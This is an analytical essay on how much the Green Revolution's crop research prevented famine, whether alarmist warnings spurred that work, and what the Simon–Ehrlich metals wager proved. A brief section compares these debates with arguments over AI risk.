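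Published estimates of plant breeding's share of the gains vary. Evenson and Gollin credit it with more than half of the real productivity growth in developing countries' farming. IAASTD's *Global Report*, an international assessment of agricultural science, cites later work by the same two economists that attributes 36 per cent of the increase in Latin American yields to plant breeding and the rest to other inputs. IDS, a British institute for development studies, holds that groundwater, farm chemicals, prices and government purchasing mattered at least as much as the seeds. Even if that is true, the same water and fertiliser might not have raised the yields of tall wheat as much as those of the new varieties.

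Indian governments supplied much of what the seeds needed. From 1965 a new state corporation bought grain at guaranteed prices, so a large harvest no longer ruined the farmers who grew it. In 1969 the government nationalised 14 banks and pushed them to lend in the countryside, where farmers borrowed to drill tube wells (narrow boreholes with a pump). Groundwater has supplied most of the newly irrigated land since then. Roy (2007), in *A delayed revolution*, argues that the environment had held Indian farming back more than the colonial institutions historians usually blame, and that the Green Revolution succeeded partly because state aid helped farmers in some regions overcome these environmental limits.

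Punjab, where the new wheat did best, already had advantages. In The Wire's *How India's Green Revolution Really Happened*, a review of Prakash Kumar's 2025 history, T.C.A. Raghavan points to the region's colonial canals, its many farmers who owned their land, and the merging of scattered plots in the 1950s. Politicians also mattered. C. Subramaniam, the minister responsible for food, dug up his five-acre garden in Delhi to sow wheat, according to ThePrint's *Hungry India, a nawabi US President, 'Mexican blood'*.

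In Africa, imported seed did little without local research. According to Evenson and Gollin, breeders tried to save time in the 1960s and 1970s by bringing in varieties from Asia and Latin America. Farmers mostly ignored these varieties, except for wheat, and suitable ones arrived only in the 1980s.

### Estimates of a world without the new varieties

The best-known estimate comes from a study that Evenson and Gollin led for CGIAR, the network of international crop research centres that includes IRRI. They published the results in the 2001 paper and again in *Science* in 2003, as *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*. They estimated the gains for each crop by multiplying the share of land under modern varieties by the advantage of those varieties over traditional ones. They then removed these gains from a computer model of the world food market, which covers 18 commodities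 and 37 countries or groups of countries, and used it to calculate the prices at which supply would again meet demand.

If developing countries had made no gains from crop breeding after 1965, food crops would have cost 35 to 66 per cent more in 1999. The increase would have been 35 per cent if farmers had kept all their other improvements, and 66 per cent if they had also lost a quarter of those. Between 32 and 42 million more children under six would have been malnourished. In South Asia the malnourished share would have been 12 to 15 percentage points higher.

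Evenson and Gollin write that many observers expected an even larger effect on prices. The effect is limited in their model because higher food prices lead farmers everywhere to plant more land, and rich countries to export more grain to poor ones, as far as the poor ones can pay. They also ran a version in which only the international centres disappeared and national breeding programmes tried to make up the loss, which produced a Green Revolution about 60 per cent as large as the real one. Even by this estimate, which CGIAR itself commissioned, the international centres account for less than half of the gain.

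One objection to the *Science* paper is that its answer depends on the model's assumptions about how farmers, traders and governments would have behaved. IATP, an American advocacy institute, makes a weaker objection, that the paper's argument amounts to saying it is hard to imagine how else hunger could have fallen. Mantell (2003) does quote a statement from the paper that it is "unclear what alternative scenario" could have met people's needs with less environmental harm. But that statement is about the environment, and the study behind the paper worked through two alternatives.

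Gollin and colleagues relied less on such assumptions. They used differences in when breeders released modern varieties of each crop, for example wheat in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, lentils in 1980 and sorghum in 1983. For 90 developing countries, they compared the yields of 16 such crops with one another and with nine minor crops, such as buckwheat and quinoa, that breeders had largely neglected. They made the comparison within each country and year, so a good monsoon or a general rise in fertiliser use, which helps all crops, does not affect the result.

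Before the release dates, the two groups' yields had moved together. Afterwards the improved crops pulled ahead, by an average of 9 per cent after ten years and 75 per cent after forty. For cereals the gain was about 1.3 per cent a year.

The next step was to work out how much each country stood to gain from the crops it was already growing in the early 1960s. If crop *k* made up a share *sₖ* of a country's food production then, and new varieties have since raised its yield by *aₖ* a year, total yields after *t* years should be Σ *sₖ*·exp(*aₖt*) times what they would otherwise have been. Crops without new varieties have *a* = 0. If a country grew half wheat and half crops without new varieties, 45 years at the average rate for cereals would make its wheat yields 1.8 times as high as they would otherwise have been, and its total yields 1.4 times as high. The average multiple for total yields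 across the real countries is 1.44.

Countries that stood to gain more from the Green Revolution did grow richer than the others. From the size of that difference, Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay would have cut income per person in the developing world by 17 per cent in 2010 and made the population 223 million larger. The population would have been larger because better harvests lowered birth rates more than they lowered death rates. Ehrlich had called extra food only a stay of execution unless population control came with it, but by this estimate the extra food itself slowed population growth. The population estimate is less certain than the income estimate, because population growth in the wheat, rice and maize countries already differed before 1965 and Gollin and colleagues had to adjust for it.

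They also estimate that if the Green Revolution had never happened, yields in 2010 would have been 49 per cent lower and incomes 51 per cent lower. They consider this scenario rather implausible, since companies or national institutes would probably have bred similar crops later.

A third study, *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues, 2020), looks at infant deaths. It uses mothers' reports of births and deaths from surveys in 37 countries, covering about 600,000 rural children born between 1961 and 2000. Nobody had recorded which villages grew modern varieties and when, so the team estimated this from maps of local crops and national adoption figures. Infant deaths fell faster than the national trend where, by this estimate, modern varieties spread faster than the national trend. An extra ten percentage points of cropland under modern varieties was associated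 with a fall of about 0.7 percentage points in infant mortality. Over the whole period, infant mortality fell from 18 to 8 per cent, and modern varieties accounted for 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points of that fall.

UC San Diego's press release, *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World*, converts the study's result into three to six million deaths averted a year by 2000. Multiplying the study's range by the roughly 115 million births a year in developing countries gives the same answer. This is the only estimate here that approaches the scale of Ehrlich's forecast, but it extrapolates a long way from the data. Almost three-quarters of the children in the study's regional comparison were African, while most of the world's births were in Asia. The estimated effect is large for India, Bangladesh and Nepal together, but it was small and statistically indistinguishable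 from zero when the team added Cambodia and the Philippines. The number of deaths averted also grew as the varieties spread, so most of them came after the 1970s, and most of these infants would have died of common illnesses rather than in a famine.

### The historians' objections

Some historians doubt that India was heading for mass starvation. Glenn Davis Stone, an environmental anthropologist, surveyed their work in an essay that GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, reposted as *Historians rethink the Green Revolution* (2019). He starts with Nick Cullather's *The Hungry World* (2010), on American food policy in Asia during the Cold War, and adds several doctoral theses, including Kapil Subramanian's on irrigation and Marci Baranski's on the idea that one wheat variety could suit many places.

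On this account, India imported wheat because of its own policies. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru put heavy industry first and accepted nearly free American grain to keep food cheap for factory workers. The grain held down the prices Indian farmers could get, while the government encouraged them to switch from rice to jute for export. During a drought that lasted from 1965 into 1967, President Lyndon Johnson spoke of famine, but reporters could not find starving peasants and later analysts found little sign of extra deaths. The rains returned in 1968, and nearly every crop did well, including those without new seeds. Wheat did best, but Stone thinks thousands of new tube wells and good prices probably contributed as much as the seeds did. Since hardly anyone starved during the drought, he doubts that many would have starved after it, and suggests replacing the usual figure of a billion lives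 saved with one "like zero."

Much of this is persuasive about the years 1965 to 1968. The first big harvest of short-stemmed wheat came in a year of good rain, so comparing it with the drought years before overstates how much the new seeds contributed. But American wheat shipments were part of the reason the drought did so little harm. India could not count on such help indefinitely, and its population has more than doubled since.

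Stone also argues from the growth of total grain output, but his figures are inconsistent. In an extract from his academic paper on the GMWatch page, growth slows from 2.8 per cent a year before the Green Revolution to 1.9 per cent during it. In The India Forum's *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* (2023), he writes that growth resumed at the same rate as before. The choice of first and last year can easily make that much difference when some are drought years. India's population was growing by about 2.2 per cent a year, so grain growth of 1.9 per cent would have meant less grain per person each year. Yet Stone also says that production rose faster than population both before and after the drought.

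Even if grain output grew at a steady rate, the new seeds could still have contributed to that growth. Until the mid-1960s, roughly half of India's growth in grain came from ploughing more land. By the early 1970s farmers were sowing nearly 140 million hectares, and that area has hardly changed since. To keep output growing, they had to get more from each hectare or harvest it twice a year, and short, quick-ripening varieties helped with both.

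Stone's point about prices is harder to answer. He observes that the government began paying more for wheat, so farmers planted more of it and less of other crops. Gollin and colleagues can rule out rain as an explanation for their results because it helps all crops, but a policy that favours wheat over lentils would look much like a better wheat seed in their data. Such policies could explain their whole result, though, only if governments in many countries had favoured each crop from about the year breeders released its first modern variety. Gollin and colleagues also cite field studies in which modern varieties yielded at least 50 per cent more than traditional ones with the same inputs. Stone replies that Borlaug's wheats were no more productive than many Indian ones until farmers gave them heavy doses of fertiliser.

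Stone is right that the fertiliser was expensive. Indian farmers used 8 kilograms for each tonne of food in 1965 and 44 kilograms by 1980, much of it imported. But in the 1960s an extra kilogram of fertiliser produced about 25 kilograms of grain, so India could replace wheat imports with a much smaller tonnage of fertiliser. By 2010 an extra kilogram produced only about 6 kilograms of grain, so his criticism is much stronger for recent decades than for the period Ehrlich wrote about.

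China gives stronger grounds than India for doubting that Borlaug's seeds prevented the predicted famines. Chinese scientists were growing their own short rice by about 1960, before IR8 existed. According to *The influence of improved wheat and maize varieties on infant mortality*, high-yield varieties in China predated the Green Revolution, and state investment in research produced many more in the 1970s and 1980s. This makes it harder to credit one man and one institute, but it doesn't weaken the case for crop research.

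### Fewer births, more trade

Falling birth rates are the other common explanation. In Noahpinion's *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong*, the economics writer Noah Smith cites them alongside the new crops and notes that world population growth has more than halved since Ehrlich wrote. Women had about five children on average in 1968 and have a little over two today. Parents have smaller families when they expect their children to survive, when girls stay at school, when people move to cities and when contraceptives are easy to get. Governments sometimes helped without using force. In the 1990s, Iran's religious leaders, worried about food, set up one of the world's most effective voluntary family planning programmes.

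The timing does not fit the failure of Ehrlich's forecast, however. The table extends his doubling time of 37 years to later dates.

| Year | Population at Ehrlich's pace | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4.4 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 1990 | 5.3 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2026 | 10.4 billion | 8.3 billion |

Fertility was already falling in the 1970s, but people were also living longer, and large generations born earlier were reaching childbearing age. So in the two decades for which Ehrlich predicted famine, the world had about as many people to feed as he expected. Lower fertility explains why the problem did not return later. China's fertility fell by about half during the 1970s, before the one-child policy. Smith finds that India's mass sterilisation campaign of the mid-1970s had no visible effect on the slow decline already under way there.

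The grain trade gave more protection in those decades than Ehrlich or the Paddocks allowed for. In 1972 the American government was paying farmers to leave about 60 million acres unplanted to keep prices up. When bad harvests and large Soviet purchases raised prices over the next two years, farmers brought most of that land back into use. Spare land in a rich country helps a poor one only if somebody pays for the grain, and governments sometimes refused. In 1974, as famine developed in Bangladesh, the United States delayed food aid because the country had sold jute sacks to Cuba.

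### Who can get food

Amartya Sen's explanation of the Bangladesh famine is part of the general theory he set out in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). People eat what they can grow, buy or receive from others, and Sen calls the food they can get in these ways their entitlement. A famine begins when the entitlements of a large group collapse. If a flood halves the days of work available to a labourer on a fixed daily wage and the price of rice doubles, the labourer can buy only a quarter as much rice as before, even if the total harvest has barely changed.

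Sen's main example was Bengal in 1943, when two to three million people died. He calculated that that year's food supply was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had raised prices, and rural labourers' wages had not kept up. Some historians think the shortage was worse than the official statistics showed, but they agree that the colonial government could have prevented many of the deaths.

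A severe food shortage can also occur without causing mass starvation. Drought struck the Indian state of Maharashtra for three years in the early 1970s, and in the worst year its cereal harvest fell to less than half the normal level. The main grains in this dry region were millet and sorghum, which breeders had done little to improve. Ehrlich and the Paddocks had singled out India and the 1970s in their predictions of famine. But the government hired people to build roads and dig wells, nearly five million of them at the peak, and traders brought in grain because people had wages to spend on it. Even so, one later estimate puts the excess deaths at about 130,000, in a state of 50 million.

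Sen gives politics much of the credit for such responses. Famines continued in India until the last years of British rule, and he argues that they then stopped because a government that faces elections and a free press risks losing power if it lets large numbers starve. China had neither during the famine of 1959–61. His argument covers famine but not everyday hunger, which India's democratic governments have tolerated for decades.

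The size of the harvest still mattered. Poor families in Asia spent more than half of their income on food. If Evenson and Gollin are right that prices would have been a third to two-thirds higher without the research, millions of labourers would have been closer to the point where a flood or a lost job meant starvation. Governments would also have had less grain in store when a drought came. Relief works and imports prevented particular famines, and the research made that easier.

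### Did research alone prevent the famines?

None of the three studies estimates how many people would have died of famine, but the figures from Gollin and colleagues allow a rough check on Ehrlich's dates. A gain of 1.3 per cent a year, starting in the mid-1960s, adds up to about 14 per cent by 1975 and 20 per cent by 1980. Without the new varieties, harvests of wheat, rice and maize in developing countries would have been about an eighth smaller in 1975 and a sixth smaller in 1980. Those losses would have been much larger than Sen's figure for Bengal in 1943, and could have killed millions in countries with bad governments. But for even 200 million people to die, nearly everything else would have had to fail as well. Farmers would have had to leave new land unploughed as prices rose, exporters to hold on to their grain, and governments to abandon relief on a scale that was rare in those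 years even among the worst of them.

The case for research is much stronger over a longer period. The same estimates imply that without the Green Revolution, yields in 2010 would have been only a quarter to a half higher than in 1964, while the population of the developing world nearly tripled. Food per person from the same land would have roughly halved. Farmers would have cleared forests and imports would have grown, but these probably could not have made up the whole difference. The Malthusians described a real danger, but they wrongly treated the yields of the 1960s as close to a limit.

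The evidence therefore still supports the claim that crop research greatly reduced hunger. The historians' findings on rain, wells and prices affect the estimate of how much it helped more than the conclusion that it helped. But research alone did not save the hundreds of millions of people whom Ehrlich expected to starve in the 1970s. The new varieties had not spread far enough by then, and trade, relief and the state of the poor countries' own farming had already made deaths on that scale unlikely.

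## Did the warnings bring about the rescue?

If plant breeders and governments did much to keep Asia fed, the people who had warned of famine might deserve some of the credit. A forecast that fails because people acted on it is called a self-defeating prediction. For example, if a radio station predicts a traffic jam on a bridge, enough drivers may take another road that the bridge stays clear.

Anyone whose prediction failed can offer the excuse that the warning prevented the disaster, so the excuse needs a test. The warning must have come before the action that prevented the disaster, reached the people who acted, and changed what they did. Dates are usually easy to check. Showing that a warning changed anything is much harder, because the people who heard it may have had other reasons to do the same thing.

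By this test, a warning can be a false alarm even when the danger is real. If other people were already dealing with the danger for their own reasons, the disaster would not have come even if everyone had ignored the warning.

| Year | Warning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | William Crookes's speech on wheat | |
| 1913 | | Factory production of ammonia for fertiliser begins |
| 1924 | Raymond Fosdick's letter to John D. Rockefeller Jr. | |
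| 1943 | | Rockefeller Foundation starts work in Mexico |
| 1948 | Vogt's *Road to Survival* | |
| 1960 | | Two foundations set up the rice institute, IRRI |
| 1965–67 | The Paddocks' *Famine 1975!* (1967) | India and Pakistan import short wheat; IRRI releases IR8 |
| 1968 | Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* | Record wheat harvests in India and Pakistan |

### Crookes and the wheat problem

In his *Address of the President before the British Association*, given in Bristol in September 1898, the British chemist Sir William Crookes said that the world was running out of land for wheat. He counted 516.5 million "bread-eaters", mostly people of European descent. At 4.5 bushels each a year for food and seed, they needed 2,324 million bushels, but the last harvest had produced only 1,921 million. After reviewing the wheat-growing countries one by one, he concluded that farmers could add at most 100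 million acres. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, that land would feed the growing number of bread-eaters only until 1931.

The alternative was to grow more on the 163 million acres already under wheat. Crookes expected the world to need 3,260 million bushels in thirty years, which meant raising the average yield by 7.3 bushels an acre, to 20. He used trials at Rothamsted, an English experimental farm, to estimate how much fertiliser this would take. Wheat grown there without manure had averaged 11.9 bushels an acre over 13 years. For the next 13 years the farm gave each acre 560 pounds a year of nitrate of soda, a mineral rich in nitrogen, along with other minerals, and the average rose to 36.4 bushels. Each extra bushel therefore took about 23 pounds of nitrate. At that rate, raising the world's yield to 20 bushels would take 12 million tons a year. Chile, the only large source,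 exported about 1.2 million, and Crookes thought its deposits would last no more than four years at the higher rate.

Most of the air is nitrogen, but wheat can use it only after it has been fixed, or combined with other elements. Crookes called fixation "one of the great discoveries awaiting the ingenuity of chemists". He proposed burning air with an electric current, and estimated that cheap power from Niagara Falls could make nitrate for £5 a ton, when Chilean nitrate cost £7 10s. He was much too hopeful about the power supply. Making 12 million tons a year would have taken about 19 gigawatts by his own figure of 14,000 kilowatt-hours a ton, more than three times what the whole river could generate.

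The German chemist Fritz Haber found a better method, which combines nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia. By 1913 Carl Bosch had made it work on an industrial scale. Crawford reports in *Blind optimism is not a cure for blind pessimism* that the Haber–Bosch process now supplies over 99 per cent of the world's nitrogen fertiliser, and that billions of people would starve without it.

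Crookes's warning came early enough to have prompted this work, and it was widely publicised. Three days after the speech, The Spectator compared it to the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 prediction of a coal famine. But Crookes said that others had been trying to fix nitrogen for years. Haber took up the problem in about 1904, when an Austrian chemical firm asked him to. German industry also had its own reasons to want a substitute for Chilean nitrate, which was also used to make explosives. Crawford praises Crookes for naming the right task but does not show that Haber acted on the speech.

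Crookes's deadline passed without a wheat shortage partly for reasons unrelated to nitrogen. The world harvested a record wheat crop in 1931, which Crawford attributes mainly to an increase in acreage. Tractors and drought-resistant wheat had made it profitable to farm land that Crookes had not expected anyone to use. Crawford calls Crookes "essentially correct", which is fair about the long-term need for nitrogen but too generous about the land. Crawford also leaves out one of Crookes's motives, his fear that without fixed nitrogen "the great Caucasian race" would lose its place to peoples who did not live on wheat.

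### What the Rockefeller Foundation feared

Leaders of the Rockefeller Foundation, the American charity that paid for Borlaug's work in Mexico, had worried about population long before that work began. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Philanthropy and Population Related Fields* quotes a 1924 letter from Raymond Fosdick, a trustee, to John D. Rockefeller Jr. Fosdick called population "one of the great perils of the future" and feared that the next generation would face a far more bitter scramble for food. He was supporting a request to fund contraception research, and Rockefeller gave the money anonymously. Fosdick was the foundation's president by 1941, when the plan for Mexico took shape, so at least one person with the power to act had long believed in the danger.

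That belief had not been enough to start a farming programme. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Mexican Agriculture Program, 1943-1965*, John Ferrell, of the foundation's health division, had lobbied for one in Mexico throughout the 1930s without success. Then the Second World War forced the foundation to abandon projects in Europe and Asia, and it needed somewhere else to send its staff. Mexico's new president, Manuel Ávila Camacho, wanted to modernise farming, and the Roosevelt administration wanted Mexico as an ally. Henry Wallace, the incoming American vice-president and a corn breeder, toured Mexican farms in 1940. He told Fosdick that nothing would do more for the country than higher yields of corn and beans. Three professors of agriculture surveyed Mexico for two months in 1941, and the foundation signed an agreement with the government in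 1943.

Historians disagree about how much the fear of overpopulation contributed to that decision. Georges (2017), in *Philanthropic Neo-Malthusianism*, argues that it was a main motive, along with American strategic interests. She traces the fear partly to the 1920s, when the shortages Americans had seen in wartime Europe made them worry about their own food supply. Nick Cullather takes a different view in *The Hungry World*, which Simpson, Foster and colleagues (2011) discuss in *Roundtable XIII-5*. In Foster's summary of his account, the Americans in Mexico "had a solution, and needed to make sure the problem fit it". Mexico had fed itself until the early 1930s and exported food to the United States.

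The timing fits Cullather's account better, at least for 1943. Fosdick had held his fears for almost twenty years and Ferrell had argued for the programme for about ten, but the foundation agreed to it only after the war changed the foundation's circumstances.

Fear of communism probably mattered more later on. A reviewer in Bookforum gives it as Washington's reason for supporting the Mexican programme, but in 1943 the United States and the Soviet Union were allies. According to a review published by IATP, what the historian John Perkins calls the "population-national security theory" took hold after the war. The theory was that population growth causes hunger, hunger causes unrest, and unrest gives communists an opportunity. Warren Weaver, the foundation's director of natural sciences, reasoned similarly in 1951. He listed among the great enemies of human welfare hunger, an expanding population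 and the "reckless instability" of people with nothing to lose, who might embrace new ideologies. *The Rockefeller Foundation and the green revolution, 1941–1956* (Perkins, 1990) finds that the foundation's scientists saw population growth as the main source of both hunger and communist subversion.

These fears do seem to have changed what the foundation did in the 1950s. In 1951 it began to dismantle its health division and put agriculture at the centre of its work abroad. One reason was its success in Mexico. Another, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, was that critics had accused the foundation of curing people of disease only to leave them to starve. William Vogt had made the same complaint in *Road to Survival*, asking whether it was kind to save people from malaria so that they could die more slowly of starvation. His book appeared five years too late to explain the start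 of the Mexican programme, but well before the foundation took that work to Asia. John D. Rockefeller III had also been urging the trustees to do something about population since the 1940s.

Neither man got the fewer births he wanted. The trustees preferred agriculture because it was much less controversial than birth control, both in the United States and with foreign governments. The warnings may therefore have helped bring about the rescue through a remedy that Vogt, at least, thought inadequate. The focus on the number of people also had a drawback. Perkins writes that the foundation's scientists ignored the question of who would get the extra food, although others had raised it with them before they began.

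In November 1948, Time's *Eat Hearty* attacked Vogt and his allies, objecting that their alarm might be "deafening the world to its opportunities". According to the magazine, agricultural scientists were sure the world could already feed twice its population. They were right, since by the late 1980s the population had doubled and was better fed. But the objection does not apply to the Rockefeller Foundation, whose leaders took the alarm seriously and spent more on agricultural research.

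### Rice, seed and *The Population Bomb*

The Rockefeller and Ford foundations set up IRRI with the Philippine government in 1960. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, Borlaug (1970) said they chose an international institute because a country with no trained agricultural scientists needed 18 to 25 years to produce enough of them, and food shortages in many countries were too urgent to wait that long. Borlaug was speaking ten years later, but his account is good evidence that the fear of hunger affected how the work was organised and how fast it went.

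After tests of the short Mexican wheat in 1963 and 1964, India imported 250 tons of seed and Pakistan imported 350 tons in 1965 for trials on farms. India then bought 18,000 tons in 1966, and Pakistan bought 42,000 tons in 1967. Borlaug estimated that importing this much seed, instead of multiplying a small stock at home, saved three to five years.

India placed its large order during the drought, while President Johnson was trying to persuade Prime Minister Indira Gandhi to call the food crisis a famine. Emily Rosenberg, another contributor to the roundtable by Simpson and colleagues, thinks the word served to "stampede" reluctant factions in both countries into accepting their governments' development plans. If so, an exaggerated alarm may have sped up the spread of the new wheat, but Indian scientists were already testing it before the drought.

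*The Population Bomb* came out in May 1968. By then Indian farmers were harvesting 16.5 million tons of wheat, a third more than their previous record, and West Pakistan was becoming self-sufficient in wheat two years earlier than Borlaug's group had predicted. The Green Revolution already had its name, which The Nation's *Where Hunger Goes* describes as an exercise in branding. William Gaud, head of the American foreign aid agency, had introduced the term in a speech that March to contrast it with the Soviet "Red Revolution".

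Ehrlich's book therefore cannot have caused the rescue, though earlier warnings may have contributed to it. The book might have helped raise money for later crop research, and most of the increase in South Asian yields came after 1970. But four international research institutes already existed by the end of 1970, and Ehrlich was urging governments to control population.

In any case, Ehrlich could not consistently claim that his warning had prevented the famines, because he had said that no crash programme could. Even if his book had inspired every such programme, their success would have refuted him. Crookes had predicted a shortage only if chemists failed to find a way to fix nitrogen, so a lack of shortages after they succeeded would not prove him wrong.

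### Naming a task and giving up

Crawford stresses this contrast. Crookes told chemists how much nitrate the world needed and what price they had to beat, but a plant breeder who read Ehrlich would have found mostly reasons to stop. Ehrlich said in 1970 that once a person realised further efforts would be futile, they might as well enjoy the time they had left, and added, "That point for me is 1972." Crawford calls this defeatism. That is a fair description of Ehrlich's view of food production, but he went on campaigning for population control for decades.

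Borlaug is harder to classify, because he agreed with Ehrlich about population more than people who contrast the two men usually mention. In his Nobel lecture he complained that most people did not understand the menace of the "Population Monster". He expected 6.5 billion people by 2000. He thought the Green Revolution could feed the world for three decades if countries carried it through fully, but that its success would be "ephemeral only" without a limit on human reproduction. Borlaug (1970) also said in his *Acceptance Speech* that there could be no permanent progress against hunger until the agencies working on food and those working on population control joined forces.

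Borlaug said the Green Revolution had given humanity a "breathing space", much as Ehrlich had called extra food a "stay of execution", but Borlaug thought the extra time was worth twenty-six years of work. He was also too pessimistic. The population in 2000 was about 6.1 billion, lower than he expected, and the gains have lasted longer than the three decades he predicted. So Crawford is right that alarm does not have to lead to giving up, and Borlaug is a better example of this than Crookes because Borlaug did the research himself.

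### Solutionism and AI

Crawford calls his own position "solutionism", which means admitting that a problem is serious and working to solve it, without assuming that it will take care of itself or that nobody can do anything. He applied this to AI in a 2023 essay for readers inclined to dismiss the risk, arguing that safety is part of progress. Early X-ray technicians lost hands to radiation because manufacturers learned about safety from accidents, whereas companies now have to test new drugs before selling them. He wanted AI developers to look for dangers in advance too, so that they could go on building. He also thought this was the only politically workable approach, because worried people would accept some other plan if nobody offered them one that let development continue.

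Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote in November 2023 that new technology often fixes the problems that older technology caused, but that this "does not happen automatically, and requires intentional human effort". His examples were the ozone layer, cleaner air and cheap solar panels. He credited the cheap solar panels to decades of public concern about the climate, which had motivated engineers and led companies and governments to pay for research.

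The history of the Green Revolution supports Buterin's claim that deliberate effort averted famine much better than his claim that public alarm prompted the effort. Developing the new wheat and rice certainly took decades of deliberate, paid work. But the fears that mattered were those of a few trustees and officials, who acted when a war, a friendly government or a drought gave them a reason to. People who warn about AI can fairly say that prevention takes work, but they cannot assume that frightening the public will produce the right work.

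One reader answered Crawford by distinguishing optimistic from pessimistic solutionists. Optimists think that almost any serious attempt at safety will succeed and that people can learn from their mistakes, because the mistakes will be small. Pessimists think that safe AI is possible but very hard to build. They expect the first ten ideas to fail for complicated reasons and expect nobody to have a safe way to test whether a system is safe, and they think a single mistake could doom everyone. The reader held the pessimistic view and suggested halting AI development until researchers know how to do it safely. Another reader pointed out that Crookes had been lucky with the chemistry. If nitrogen had been harder to fix, governments might have had to ration it while they paid for a huge research effort.

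This is a good objection to Crawford's position on AI, because he rules out slowing down before anyone knows how hard the problem is. It shows only that the answer depends on the difficulty of the problem and the time available, not that the pessimistic reader is right about AI. Bosch had a working factory 15 years after Crookes's speech, and 18 years before the date Crookes had given for the shortage. The Mexican programme took 25 years to lead to the big harvests in South Asia, and when a disease killed Borlaug's plants, he could sow again the next season.

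Other research tasks have taken much longer than the people who identified them hoped. In his Nobel lecture, Borlaug described a dream in which scientists in 1990 developed bacteria that supplied wheat, rice and maize with 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare from the air, at no cost. His goal was as clear as Crookes's, but grain farmers still rely mainly on fertiliser from the Haber–Bosch process.

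## What did the Simon–Ehrlich wager prove, and can AI risk be bet on?

Ehrlich's bet with Julian Simon was on the prices of five metals, not on whether people would starve. Ehrlich lost, and his critics often bring up the bet right after his failed famine predictions. The Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, did so after Ehrlich's death, and ended by urging readers not to let "today's fashionable doom-mongers" panic them into bad policies.

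### Why Simon expected cheaper metals

Simon had once worried about population growth himself. According to Econlib, he changed his mind after reading Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse's *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), which showed that the cost of producing a unit of minerals had fallen steadily between 1890 and 1957.

Simon's explanation, in his 1981 book *The Ultimate Resource*, was that a larger and richer population pushes up the price of copper, and the higher price leads people to use less, find more ore or switch to substitutes. Pinker also argues that higher prices have this effect. Simon held that these efforts eventually more than make up for the shortage, so copper ends up cheaper than before.

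The last step is the doubtful one. A high price rewards people for trying, but it can't guarantee that they will succeed well enough to push the price below where it started. If companies have to dig poorer ore every year and their methods improve slowly, the price can settle at a higher level. Simon answered that a larger population has more people working on each shortage, and that so far they had kept solving them. In 1950 the world had known iron reserves of 19 billion tons. Over the next thirty years smelters used 11 billion tons, yet by 1980 the reserves stood at 93 billion. Reserves can grow this way because they include only the ore that companies have found and could mine at a profit, and companies don't look for ore they won't need for a century.

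Simon also argued that resources are in effect infinite, since nobody can say where the supply ends. This argument is much weaker, because a quantity can be finite even if nobody knows its size.

### Five metals and a cheque

The bet began with Ehrlich's remark that he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. In 1980 Simon offered to take that bet or, more realistically, to stake $10,000 that raw materials free of government control would not rise in price. Ehrlich could choose the materials and any date more than a year away. He and two Berkeley colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. Simon then cut the stake to $1,000, saying that the principle mattered more than the money, and Ehrlich's side complained. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, by Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, points out that the cut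 saved Ehrlich's side $5,184.63.

The parties took the amount of each metal that $200 would buy in 1980 and agreed to value the same amounts again in 1990. If the basket was worth more than $1,000 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if less, Ehrlich would. The terms slightly favoured Ehrlich. He could lose at most the inflation-adjusted $1,000, because a price cannot fall below zero, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. The contract would lapse if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. American troops were already in Saudi Arabia by then, but the fighting with Iraq did not start until January.

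Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07 that October, which implies that the metals had lost about 36 per cent of their value after inflation. American consumer prices had risen by about 58 per cent over the decade, so the original $1,000 worth of metal needed to be worth about $1,580 for the bet to end in a tie. The cheque implies that it was worth about $1,004, which is $576 short. HumanProgress also gives the fall as 36 per cent. Blackman's *Wanna bet on that hypothesis?* gives it as 57.6 per cent (and misprints the sum as $567.07), and Capitalism Magazine's *Reason vs Faith* (1998) puts it at over 50 per cent. Neither figure accounts for the fact that Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars.

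Econlib's figures for each metal give nearly the same answer.

| Metal | Change in price after inflation, 1980–90 | What $200 worth in 1980 fetched in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | −18% | $259 |
| Chromium | −40% | $190 |
| Nickel | −3% | $307 |
| Tin | −72% | $88 |
| Tungsten | −57% | $136 |
| Whole basket | −38% | $980 |

Copper and nickel prices therefore rose in nominal dollars, although *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) and *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) both state that all five metals fell.

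Simon's offer also covered grain, so Ehrlich could have bet on something much closer to his famine forecast. He would have lost that bet too, since American farmers got about $3.90 a bushel for wheat in 1980 and about $2.60 in 1990, before adjusting for inflation. But the price of wheat would not have settled the argument about famine either, because Ethiopians starved in the 1980s while wheat was getting cheaper on the world market.

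### How much can one decade prove?

Politics explains part of Simon's win. Governments had propped up the price of tin through an international cartel until it ran out of money in October 1985 and the price collapsed. Simon had wanted materials free of that kind of control. He would have won without tin, though, since the other four metals fell by an average of about 30 per cent.

Kiel and colleagues asked who would have won if Simon and Ehrlich had made the same bet in other years. Using prices from 1900 to 2008, they simulated buying equal dollar amounts of the five metals in each year and checked the value ten years later. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 per cent. He would also have won 59.5 per cent of bets lasting 25 years. The decade from 1980 was one of the 15 worst he could have picked, and the one from 1998 to 2008 was the best. They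 conclude that luck is always more useful than skill in a gamble.

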